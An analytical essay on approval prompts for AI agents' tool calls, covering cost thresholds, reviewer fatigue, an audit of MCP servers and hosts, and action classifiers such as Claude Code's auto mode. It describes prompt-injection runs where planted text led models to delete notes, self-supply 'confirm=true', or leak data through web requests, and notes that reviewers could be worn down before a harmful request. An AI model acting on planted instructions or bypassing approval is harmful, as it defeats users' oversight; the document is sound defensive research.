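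A refusal isn't always safe, either. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that the 1975 principle of denying access by default rests on the unstated assumption that people use computers to obtain information. A refusal then leaves them no worse off than before, but it may leave someone worse off if they need to control a machine. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters restarted repeatedly to restore the connection and eventually stopped heating the buildings. Massacci suggests that the outcome could have been worse if the software had also refused manual control.

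Suppose an agent with a tool called `revoke_password` discovers at midnight that a password has leaked. The tool is destructive because it permanently disables the password. But if the host holds the call until the user wakes up, an attacker has seven more hours to use the password. In this case, the formula's K, the harm from not running a call that the user would have wanted, is very large.

Another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, psychological acceptability, also favors restraint. It calls for protection that people can easily use correctly as a matter of routine. A default fails that test if it leads users to approve everything or to start the agent in bypass mode. The calculations so far hold the catch rate r fixed, so they don't show whether additional prompts also lower it enough to increase the total harm.

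Assuming the worst is therefore a reasonable default for tools that could do expensive, irreversible damage, if users read their prompts and can answer them quickly. It does more harm than good for tools that could at most lose a scratch file.

### A third label: "unknown"

Whoever labels `sync_folder` can also postpone the choice between "safe" and "dangerous" and get better evidence. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Researchers now call this the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the cost-based version of Chow's idea, in which declining carries a penalty and the program declines when that penalty is lower than the expected penalty for a mistake.

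For a tool, declining costs as much as finding out what the tool does. Suppose someone paid $90 an hour can find out what `sync_folder` does by reading its code for ten minutes, which costs $15. Suppose also that agents will call the tool 1,000 times, a harmful call costs $10,000, h is one in 1,000 and r is 0.136. The costs of the two wrong labels are then as follows (author's calculation).

- If the tool is harmless but labeled dangerous, it triggers 1,000 needless prompts, which cost $500.
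- If the tool is dangerous but labeled safe, the expected loss that prompts would have prevented is $1,360. Those prompts would have cost $500, so the wrong label costs $860 on balance.

The standard rule gives 500 / (500 + 860), or 37%, the same label threshold as before. With a at 30%, the three choices compare like this:

| Choice for `sync_folder` | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Label it safe | 0.3 × $860 = $258 |
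| Label it dangerous | 0.7 × $500 = $350 |
| Label it unknown and read the code | $15 |

Reading the code is by far the cheapest choice, and it stays the cheapest for any a between about 2% and 97%. Outside that range, a guess is reliable enough to cost less. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also uses two thresholds, with human review between them and automatic decisions on either side. It assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, which is too optimistic for code that calls outside services. But even if the reader of `sync_folder` picked the wrong label one time in ten, the expected cost of reading the code would rise only to about $76.

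The number of calls matters more. If a user's agent will call `sync_folder` only ten times, the label "safe" has an expected cost of $2.58, so spending $15 to read the code is wasteful. With these numbers, reading the code is worth $15 only if the agent will make more than about 60 calls. A registry or a large company can spread the $15 over all of its users, so it has a much better reason to investigate than any single user does.

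Labeling a tool "unknown" helps only if someone acts on the label. Until the investigation is finished, the host must still either run each call, which treats the tool as safe, or ask first, which treats it as dangerous. Reading the code also can't settle every question. A remote server's code may be unavailable. `execute_sql` can certainly destroy data, so the only doubt is whether a particular query will, and reading the tool's code won't resolve that.

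The limits of the "unknown" range also depend on how accurate the probability estimates are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff, and a separate threshold for each class does better. The test used satellite-style sensor images, not software, but estimates based on a tool's name and description surely contain errors too.

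The Model Context Protocol has no "unknown" value for its hints. An author who is unsure can leave a hint empty, but an author who has never heard of hints leaves it empty too, and both tools default to "destructive". If a registry recorded "unknown" explicitly, its reviewers could distinguish tools that someone had examined without reaching an answer from tools that nobody had examined.

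## Can asking more often make an agent less safe?

The thresholds so far are based on a fixed catch rate r, so a needless prompt only wastes the user's time. If each prompt makes the user less attentive to later ones, a false alarm may also lead the user to approve a dangerous call they would otherwise have refused. A host that asks more often could then let more harm through.

### An example with 200 calls (author's calculation)

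Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in a session and two of them, at random positions, are dangerous. The user refuses 17% of dangerous calls in the first 50 prompts and 5% in later prompts. Anthropic measured roughly these rates among its testers, early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. The sudden drop after the fiftieth prompt is an assumption, because the published figures don't show where the decline happened.

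If the host asks before every call, each dangerous call has a one in four chance of falling within the first 50 prompts. The user's average catch rate is therefore 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5%, or 8%. In a session with two dangerous calls, the user stops an average of 0.16 dangerous calls.

Now suppose the host asks only about tools labeled dangerous, and one of the two dangerous calls is to a tool mislabeled as safe. The user sees ten prompts, one of them for the other dangerous call. All ten fall within the first 50 prompts, where the catch rate is 17%, so the user stops 0.17 dangerous calls on average. That is slightly more than when the host asks before every call, even though the labels miss half of the dangerous calls. If the catch rate had stayed at 17% throughout, asking before every call would have stopped 0.34, twice as many as with the labels.

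The gap between 0.16 and 0.17 is tiny, and under both policies more than 1.8 of the two dangerous calls go through on average. The bigger difference is that the user answers 190 fewer prompts, which saves $95 at the earlier price of 50 cents each.

A host that asks less often must still ask about enough of the dangerous calls. The table shows what share of them the labels must flag to protect the user as much as asking about every call would.

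| Prompts in the session | Average catch rate | Share of dangerous calls that labels must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 47% |
| 50 | 17% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 73% |
| 150 | 9% | 89% |
| 200 | 8% | 100% |

A host that picked 100 of the 200 calls at random would ask about only half of the dangerous ones, well short of the 73% it needs. Cutting prompts at random therefore makes the user less safe, even with this much fatigue.

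The result still holds if the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts instead of dropping suddenly. Asking every time then stops 0.13 dangerous calls, and the poor labels stop 0.16. But this assumes that the prompts cause the decline. If the testers who saw more than 50 prompts clicked faster from the start, each user's catch rate stays the same all session, and asking every time stops twice as many dangerous calls as the poor labels.

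### A threshold that includes attention (author's derivation)

With a fixed catch rate, the host should ask when the probability of harm, p, exceeds c / (rL), where c is the cost of a prompt and L the possible loss. To include fatigue, let δ be the amount by which one prompt lowers the catch rate for later prompts, and let D be the number of dangerous calls expected among the later prompts it affects. If those calls would also cost L each, the prompt causes an expected δ × D × L of later harm. Asking is worthwhile when

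p × r × L > c + δ × D × L

so the threshold becomes

p > c / (rL) + δD / r

In the example's steady decline, each of the first 50 prompts lowers the catch rate by 0.24 percentage points. At the start of the session r is 17%, and the labels will flag one dangerous call, so D is 1. If a prompt costs $0.50 and the loss is $10,000, the first term is 0.03% and the second is 1.4%. Fatigue therefore raises the threshold from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 70.

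In the example, one in ten flagged calls is dangerous, which is far above the new threshold, so the host should ask about them. One of the 190 unflagged calls is dangerous, or about 0.5%. That is well above the old threshold but below the new one, so the host should let the unflagged calls run.

The second term doesn't contain L because a larger loss raises the value of this prompt and later ones in the same proportion. Without fatigue, a large enough loss justifies a prompt before almost any call, but this is no longer true with fatigue if later dangers would cause equally large losses.

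The threshold also rises as prompts accumulate. After 25 prompts, the catch rate r has fallen to 11%, and the threshold is about 2.2% if the dangerous call is still to come. Once r reaches its floor of 5%, further prompts can't lower it, so δ is zero and the threshold drops back to 0.1%. A needless prompt therefore does the most harm while the user is still paying attention.

The effect is smaller when dangerous calls are rarer. If only one session in twenty contains a dangerous call that the host will ask about, D is 0.05 and the threshold at the start is about 0.1%. This is still more than three times the threshold without fatigue.

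### Turan's simulation

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same tradeoff for a coding agent. Turan labeled the simulation's 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. Most are deliberately hard to judge. Of these, 54 are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 are disguised or hostile, such as a delete command hidden in encoded text. Another 16 look alarming, but 12 of them are harmless.

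A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. The host asks about every action that scores at or above a threshold and runs the others. Turan assigned these costs to the possible outcomes:

| Turan's label | Run without asking | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

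Under these costs, asking about almost everything is better if the reviewer never tires. Running all 125 actions without asking would cost 1,810 points, and asking about all of them would cost 73 (author's arithmetic). A perfect guard could save 42 of those 73 points by running the safe actions without asking. But running just one action that should be blocked costs 49 points more than asking about it, which exceeds the whole saving.

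The guard had to ask about nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one. A stronger language model helped a little, because the policy with the lowest loss then let a few actions run without asking.

Turan next replaced the tireless reviewer with one whose reliability falls as prompts accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of prompts so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can handle before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points per prompt, reaching 60% at the 45th prompt and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

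Turan tried different thresholds for three capacities and counted how many of the 83 dangerous actions got through, either because the host didn't ask or because the tired reviewer approved them. Dangerous actions are those that need approval or should be blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
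|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For every capacity, the host did best by asking about 80 or 90 of the 125 actions. Asking about all 125 let through another 13 to 17 percentage points of the danger.

Adding up the catch rates shows why (author's calculation). With a capacity of 25, the first 80 prompts protect the host as much as 52 perfect reviews would, and the last 45 add the equivalent of only nine more. The host can do without those last nine if the 45 actions it stops asking about are mostly safe, because the remaining dangerous actions then reach the reviewer earlier, when the catch rate is higher. If it stopped asking about 45 actions chosen at random, the reviewer would catch about 34 dangerous actions instead of 40.

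The order of the actions probably exaggerates the gap. Turan's formula implies that if the order were random, asking about everything would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of the danger for the three capacities. Turan's figures are three to eight percentage points higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late in the list, when the simulated reviewer was tired.

The model also implies that somebody could deliberately wear a reviewer down with harmless requests before making a harmful one.

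### What the simulation assumes

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. If the curve were flat, asking about everything would always let the least danger through.

The simulated reviewer is also far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. It catches everything when fresh, and even when exhausted it catches 20%, which is more than the testers caught early in a session. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates the share of danger that gets through.

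The dangerous actions are unusually common (83 of 125, or 66%), and many of them are not very dangerous. The simulation counts it as a failure when a tired reviewer approves any of the 52 "needs approval" actions, but a careful reviewer might have approved many of them too. Turan's cost table weights some mistakes ten times as heavily as others, but the best shares in the results table count every dangerous action equally.

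Other people might have labeled the actions differently. To test this, Turan had a language model label them three times, once each as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean about 71% agreement (40% plus 0.52 of the remaining 60%).

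Researchers usually call this level of agreement moderate. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe and 38 dangerous, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe and 80 dangerous. The three personas' majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. Human raters might agree more or less than three roles played by a model, so the kappa is only a rough guide to how open to dispute the labels are.

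### Earlier models of limited reviewers

The idea that a more sensitive alarm can hurt performance is about forty years old. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed control rooms and flight decks where an automatic alarm supports a human monitor. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, they showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's threshold is high enough to keep false alarms fairly rare.

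Turan credits two more recent models from learning to defer, a field in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limited how many cases each person can take. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert and a classifier are to judge a case correctly, then divides the cases among them to keep the cost of errors low.

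The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In their main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm. Across all settings, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the setting where false alarms cost the least, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

The analysts in DeCCaF do not tire, so they are as accurate on the last case as on the first. If a user can properly review only a fixed number of prompts, say ten a day, the host should use them for the ten calls where a review prevents the largest expected loss. The threshold for asking then depends on how many risky calls the agent makes in a day, and a busier agent needs a higher threshold.

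Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, accounted for the expert's fatigue with a system called FALCON, which counts the cases it has already given to the expert. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error when to use the expert, so it may hand over a hard case early in a session but decide an equally hard one itself later.

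On four collections of images, FALCON was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best rival method, averaged over different divisions of work between the expert and the classifier. When every method trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Keeping track of a reviewer's workload therefore helps little if reviewers tire slowly.

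When the expert is tired, FALCON can also have a classifier make the decision instead. A host with only fixed labels lacks this option, so if it decides not to ask, the call runs.

### Evidence that reviewers tire, and evidence that they don't

The best evidence against a steep fatigue curve comes from breast cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in ordinary clinical work. The experts found the same share of cancers throughout runs of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became rarer, as the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% by the 200th case.

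Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women in this study, making it about as rare as danger is in the 200-call example. So a long series of mostly harmless cases doesn't necessarily make people miss the harmful ones. But the screeners were trained specialists who knew that a missed cancer could kill somebody, and they chose when to take breaks. An agent's prompts interrupt users who are often trying to do something else.

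Other studies of radiologists did find more errors after much longer periods of work. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which ten trainees worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% of images earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. That increase is much smaller than the one on Turan's curve, where a reviewer with a capacity of 25 goes from missing nothing to missing 80% within 65 prompts.

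Software reviewers may become more lenient toward AI agents' code over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

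Yu and colleagues think habit explains this pattern better than justified trust does, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. If reviewers were instead approving out of habit, a night's rest may not restore their attention. A needless prompt would then lower the catch rate in later sessions too, which increases D and raises the threshold further.

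### An experiment that would measure the curve

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the number of questions agents ask human reviewers, but calls the benefit to reviewers' attention "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result." Turan likewise proposes studying real reviewers to replace the assumed curve.

Such a study could extend Anthropic's experiment by randomly choosing when each participant sees the dangerous command, for example after 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmless prompts. If the later groups caught the command less often, the earlier prompts would have to be the cause. Another useful design comes from part of the mammogram study, in which two experts examined the same cases in opposite orders.

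A study with about 100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% (author's calculation). Detecting a fall from 17% to 14% would take about 2,300 people per group. A modest study could therefore show whether the catch rate falls sharply, but only a large one could show exactly how it declines over the first few prompts. That early decline matters most to a host that asks only ten times per session.

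The study should also vary how quickly the prompts arrive and what share of them are dangerous, because either could lower the catch rate without any fatigue. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested both with industrial alarms that arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well people detected the alarms that mattered, but the share of such alarms did not. If agents' prompts work the same way, a host could protect the user's attention by spacing its prompts out, without asking about fewer calls. If the number of prompts is what matters, the host has to raise its threshold. If the number, pace and share all have no effect on the catch rate, extra prompts only take up time and the simpler threshold c / (rL) is correct.

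## What happens if every tool not marked safe triggers a prompt?

The Model Context Protocol treats unlabeled tools as destructive by default, but few hosts act on that default. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host asked before running any tool that its author had not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired destructive tools with 25 popular applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool can currently run without approval. The new policy would reduce that share to 5.4%. For tools that looked suspicious but were harmless, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

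### How the audit chose and judged the tools

The official registry links to 29,242 code repositories on GitHub. Yao and colleagues narrowed these to 17,554 public, active repositories in three common programming languages, then took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program searched the code of these 1,000 repositories, found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. It flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", its author had marked it destructive, its action was described as permanent, or its code included a confirmation step.

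The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies independently read each tool's code and judged whether the tool was destructive and what the server did before running it. They agreed on whether the tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and a third model decided the rest. This left 269 destructive tools and 97 harmless ones. The researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to account for destructive tools the program had not flagged.

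| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can pass the question on, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

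The split between the first two rows is very uncertain because a few repositories with many tools can shift it. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 43% to 88%. The combined figure of 90% is more certain, with an interval from 82% to 95%.

A server can send the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default. If the host cannot pass the question on, 130 of them either run anyway or let the model confirm instead, and only 38 refuse to run.

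### What the applications do by default

Of the audit's 41 open-source hosts, 25 are applications and 16 are developer kits, which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent read each host's source code and traced what happens between the model's request and the tool call. A second agent, from another company, repeated this for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time.

Of the 25 applications, 16 have no approval step for an ordinary tool call and seven ask before almost every call. Codex CLI uses the tool's labels to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. All 16 developer kits leave approval to the programmer. Eight of the 25 applications (32%) have a rule that can make them ask by default. This is close to the 37.2% that Majeed and colleagues found among 1,723 hosts, although they counted any approval step in the code, whether or not it was on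 by default.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications, for 6,725 pairs, and weighted each tool by the number of registry tools it represents. For each pair, they determined whether a person must approve the call under default settings. In 60.7% of pairs, nobody has to. That is slightly below the 64% of applications that have no approval step, because servers rarely request approval or reject a call.

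A share of pairs is a poor measure of how many users or calls go unprotected, because it counts every application equally and can give a tool that nobody calls as much weight as one that agents call all day. The share also depends on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. The researchers relied on documentation for those seven because they could not read the code.

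The current defaults hardly distinguish dangerous tools from harmless ones. Users have to answer a prompt in about 35% of pairs with a destructive tool and in 32.5% of pairs with a flagged but harmless one (author's calculation from the audit's figures). The labels make little difference because most of these applications prompt users about nearly everything or nothing.

In the audit's live runs, planted text told models to delete a second note, and correctly labeling the tool as destructive did not stop them. None of the four developer kits in these runs had an approval step. When the label was the only safeguard, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Requiring the model to set `confirm=true` helped little. Even when the planted text did not mention this setting, the models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

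### What each change would achieve

Yao and colleagues compared the proposed policy with two changes that rely more on servers. The table gives their results for the 25 applications.

| Policy | Destructive: runs without approval | Destructive: server refuses | Flagged but harmless: user must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
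| Every host asks unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has approved | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having hosts pass servers' questions to the user changes little because so few servers send any. Blocking every call to a destructive tool until the user approves it through such a question would stop all unapproved calls, but would also make most of these tools unusable, because most hosts cannot show the question to the user. The server would also block some calls the user had already approved in the host, because it cannot detect that approval.

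Prompting for every tool not marked safe works much better, but mainly because it means prompting for nearly every tool. Compared with prompting for all of them, trusting the "safe" labels avoids 17.4% of the prompts for flagged but harmless tools and lets 5.4% of the destructive tools run without approval.

At least one large product already has a stricter version of the policy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT in this mode treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write action, and write actions need confirmation by default. Labeling a tool "non-destructive" therefore doesn't remove the prompt. Yao and colleagues note that a rule like this would also prompt for destructive tools whose developers wrongly marked them non-destructive. They add that it would increase the number of prompts, but they did not estimate by how much.

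The same rule over-labels harmless tools that lack annotations. Taylor's *Quick Fix* describes a server whose tools only fetch data from a blogging site. ChatGPT showed all of them as write tools until he added the missing annotations. Over-labeling usually goes unreported, and Taylor's case is a partial exception because he was using his own tools and could correct their labels, which most users can't do.

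A user may also be unable to tell why a prompt appeared. A March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that no host displayed annotations in its approval prompts. A tool marked destructive and a tool that was never labeled would then produce the same prompt.

### The destructive tools that would still run unseen

The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which the tool's author marked a destructive tool read-only or non-destructive and the server doesn't prompt for confirmation either. The figure is the same for the 25 applications and for all 41 hosts because, under this policy, whether the host prompts depends on the label, not on the host's old default.

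Some of these labels may be defensible. Marking `send_email` non-destructive, for example, is wrong under the audit's definition but correct under MCP's.

But the 5.4% covers only destructive tools that the rule-based program flagged. The program flagged some tools partly because they had a "destructive" label, so correctly labeled tools are overrepresented in this group. Tools with a destructive label and no confirmation on the server make up about 35% of the flagged destructive tools but only 20% of all destructive tools. When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools that the program missed, the share that would run without approval rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

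The true share could be higher. The program failed to find many of the missed tools at all, so the researchers had no record of their annotations. They assumed that these tools had none and would trigger a prompt, but any that were labeled "safe" would run without one.

### How many prompts the policy would add

The 82.6% applies only to tools that the program had flagged, often for an alarming name, and that the language models then judged harmless. A tool called `list_files` would rarely be among them.

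For tools in general, the number of prompts depends mainly on how many tools have no annotations. That share was 58.8% in Afsar's sample and 47.2% in Trofimov and Novikov's census with the largest publisher excluded. The servers in Afsar's sample annotated either all of their tools or none, so how many prompts a user saw would depend on which servers they installed. The median server offered eight tools, and all eight would trigger prompts if the server had no annotations.

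Whether the added prompts are worthwhile depends on how many unlabeled tools are dangerous. The audit of 40 repositories gives a rough estimate, because it covered every tool the language models could find. The models classified 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive, whereas developers declare only about 3% of remote tools destructive. Even allowing for the audit's broader definition and different sample, many dangerous tools are unlabeled.

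Suppose that 21% of unlabeled tools are destructive and, as before, that a prompt costs $0.50 and one in 1,000 calls to a destructive tool is harmful. By the earlier formula, prompting for unlabeled tools is worthwhile with a perfect reviewer if the average harmful call costs more than about $2,400. With reviewers who refuse 13.6% of dangerous calls, as in Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about $17,500. Both thresholds are the author's calculations and leave out fatigue, which would raise them.

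### Why rules miss dangers and language models overstate them

A registry could avoid many needless prompts by labeling tools itself. Tens of thousands of tools are too many to label by hand, so the registry would need an automatic method, and the audit tested two.

The rule-based program flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories. It did not find 131 of them in the code, often because the server registered them through a framework the program didn't recognize or generated them from a table. It found the other 134 but detected no sign of danger in them.

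Better engineering can fix the first problem. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a more thorough program that found 94% of the tools in 50 Python projects and all the tools in 50 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The second problem would remain, because the audit's program flagged only 29% of the 188 destructive tools it found. At that rate, a program that found all 319 would still flag only about 92 (author's calculation).

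These misses happen because the program calls a tool dangerous only if it recognizes a sign of danger, so anything unfamiliar counts as safe. `sync_folder` would probably pass, because neither its name nor its description mentions deletion. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same error. A program that inspected code caught both of the vulnerable Python servers in a test collection but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly read JavaScript. Running the servers and watching what they did exposed all nine.

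The language models in the audit erred in the other direction, by calling too many tools destructive. Two people labeled a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure whether 56 were destructive, and they disagreed with the models about five. The models had called all five destructive, but the people considered the actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. If this pattern holds throughout the audit, about 12% of the tools it counts as destructive are not.

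The definition of "destructive" probably contributes to this strictness. A tool counts as destructive if even one possible call does irreversible damage, and a model that reads the code closely can often find such a call. The code gives the model plenty of evidence of what a tool can change but little evidence that the change is reversible, since that may depend on backups or permissions the code doesn't show.

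Five disagreements are too few to show that language models rarely miss a danger. The models had called 48 of the 60 tools destructive, so only the other 12 could have revealed a missed danger. If the models were equally likely to be wrong about any tool, all five errors would still fall among the 48 about 31% of the time (author's calculation). The researchers also tested the models on 54 tools and servers with known answers. The models got every one right, but the answers concerned the kind of confirmation, not whether the tool was destructive.

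### More evidence can lead to more restrictions

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) studied how a tool's label changes as the evidence about it grows. They collected 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious ones had the descriptions and visible behavior of ordinary tools, but their code also did something harmful. One converted PDF files to text and secretly sent the contents over the network.

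ToolGuardian is a system that admits a tool fully, admits it with restrictions or a warning, or rejects it. The table shows results for its main version, which applies fixed logical rules. Each row adds a source of evidence to the sources used in the row above.

| Evidence | Harmless tools: admitted, restricted, rejected | Malicious tools: admitted, restricted or warned about, rejected |
|---|---|---|
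| Description | 0, 3, 5 | 3, 0, 5 |
| Requests to the operating system | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 3, 5 |
| Effects observed in a test run | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 2, 6 |
| Source code | 0, 6, 2 | 0, 1, 7 |

Descriptions alone were useless, since the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. Watching the tools run helped a great deal. Reading the source code then caught one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two harmless ones.

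The rules never fully admitted a harmless tool, whatever the evidence. From the second row on, they restricted or rejected all 16 tools. A host that asked the user about every restricted tool would ask about everything, so the labels would save no prompts. Ravindran and Deochake also tried a language model and a simpler scoring program on the same facts. With the source code included, neither fully admitted any of the eight harmless tools, and the scoring program rejected five of them.

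Many of these restrictions were reasonable, because "harmless" in this study means that the tool hides nothing malicious. Several of these tools can still run any command on the user's computer. One of the two rejected tools was a terminal controller, which would count as destructive in the audit by Yao and colleagues. Restricting the weather lookup and the PDF converter is harder to justify.

The study can illustrate a pattern, but eight tools in each group are too few to measure a rate. Two rejections out of eight are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 65% (author's calculation).

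Part of the difficulty is that a fixed label has to cover every possible use of a tool. Ravindran and Deochake also gave the system 20 invented scenarios in which it knew the user's task, and it correctly allowed or blocked all 20. But they designed the rules and the scenarios together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules worked as intended.

### Exempting tools that only read

Someone labeling a small set of tools by hand can identify those that need no prompt. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, did this for 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to make an agent act against its user. Shavit classified 44 tools from their descriptions as local reads, which only look up the user's own data, and 24 as writes or other outward actions. The remaining tool, `get_webpage`, reads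 from outside.

Shavit used these labels to improve a system that flags suspicious calls. Before each task, a language model sees the user's request and the list of available tools, and plans which tools and arguments the task should need. An ordinary program then flags any call that departs from the plan. For example, if a user asks who is coming to an event, the plan contains calendar and contact lookups. If text planted in the event's description then leads the agent to call `send_email`, the program blocks the call.

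A plan can also omit something the task needs, which makes the program flag a harmless call. Simple lookups caused many of these false alarms, so Shavit let the 44 local reads skip the check. The table gives the results for 76 test tasks. Without any defense, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded.

| Tools that skip the check | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks with a flag | Attacks that still do harm |
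|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| 44 local reads | 13.9% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| 44 local reads and `get_webpage` | 8.6% | 26.8% | 5.8% |

Exempting local reads removed nearly half of the false alarms on calls without letting more attacks do harm. Two simpler versions of the check showed the same pattern. Also exempting `get_webpage` removed more false alarms but nearly tripled the share of attacks that did harm, because an agent can leak data through the web address it requests.

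The 2.0% stayed unchanged partly because of how Shavit counted. An attack often begins with a lookup, such as a search of the user's email, and does its damage in a later step. The last column covers only the first malicious call that is not a local read, so exempting local reads could hardly have made the result worse. If any malicious call counts, including lookups, the share of attacks that pass the first check rises from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit's measure is more useful if reading does no harm by itself, but it would miss an attack that leaked data through reads alone.

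The results also come from recorded runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that planted text could easily mislead. In a small live test by Shavit, a newer model followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so the test could not show whether the exemption is safe in current agents. The reduction in false alarms may apply better to current agents, since it was measured in runs without an attack.

A host can't copy this exemption by skipping the prompt for every tool with `readOnlyHint`. That would exempt `get_webpage`, which is correctly labeled read-only under MCP's definition because it modifies nothing, but which can send a request to any address an attacker chooses. The host would also have to check `openWorldHint` and keep asking about tools that interact with outside systems. That would restore the prompts for Taylor's tools, which are read-only but fetch articles from one known website.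 Both hints are the same for Taylor's tools and `get_webpage`, so the host can't use them to tell these tools apart.

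## How have action classifiers traded the two errors?

Unlike a fixed label, an action classifier can treat two calls to `get_webpage` differently. It still makes both kinds of error, and its developers must decide how many harmless calls they will block to stop one additional dangerous call. Anthropic has published error rates that show how it made this choice for Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

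### How auto mode handles a call

Auto mode sorts the agent's calls into three groups, as Anthropic explains:

- Calls to built-in tools that only read or search run immediately, as do calls that match a user's own narrow allow-rules.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. Anthropic's reason is that users can review them later through version control, which records changes to the files.
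- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

If a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a command that deletes a branch on the shared server reaches the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it finds no problem, the command runs. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

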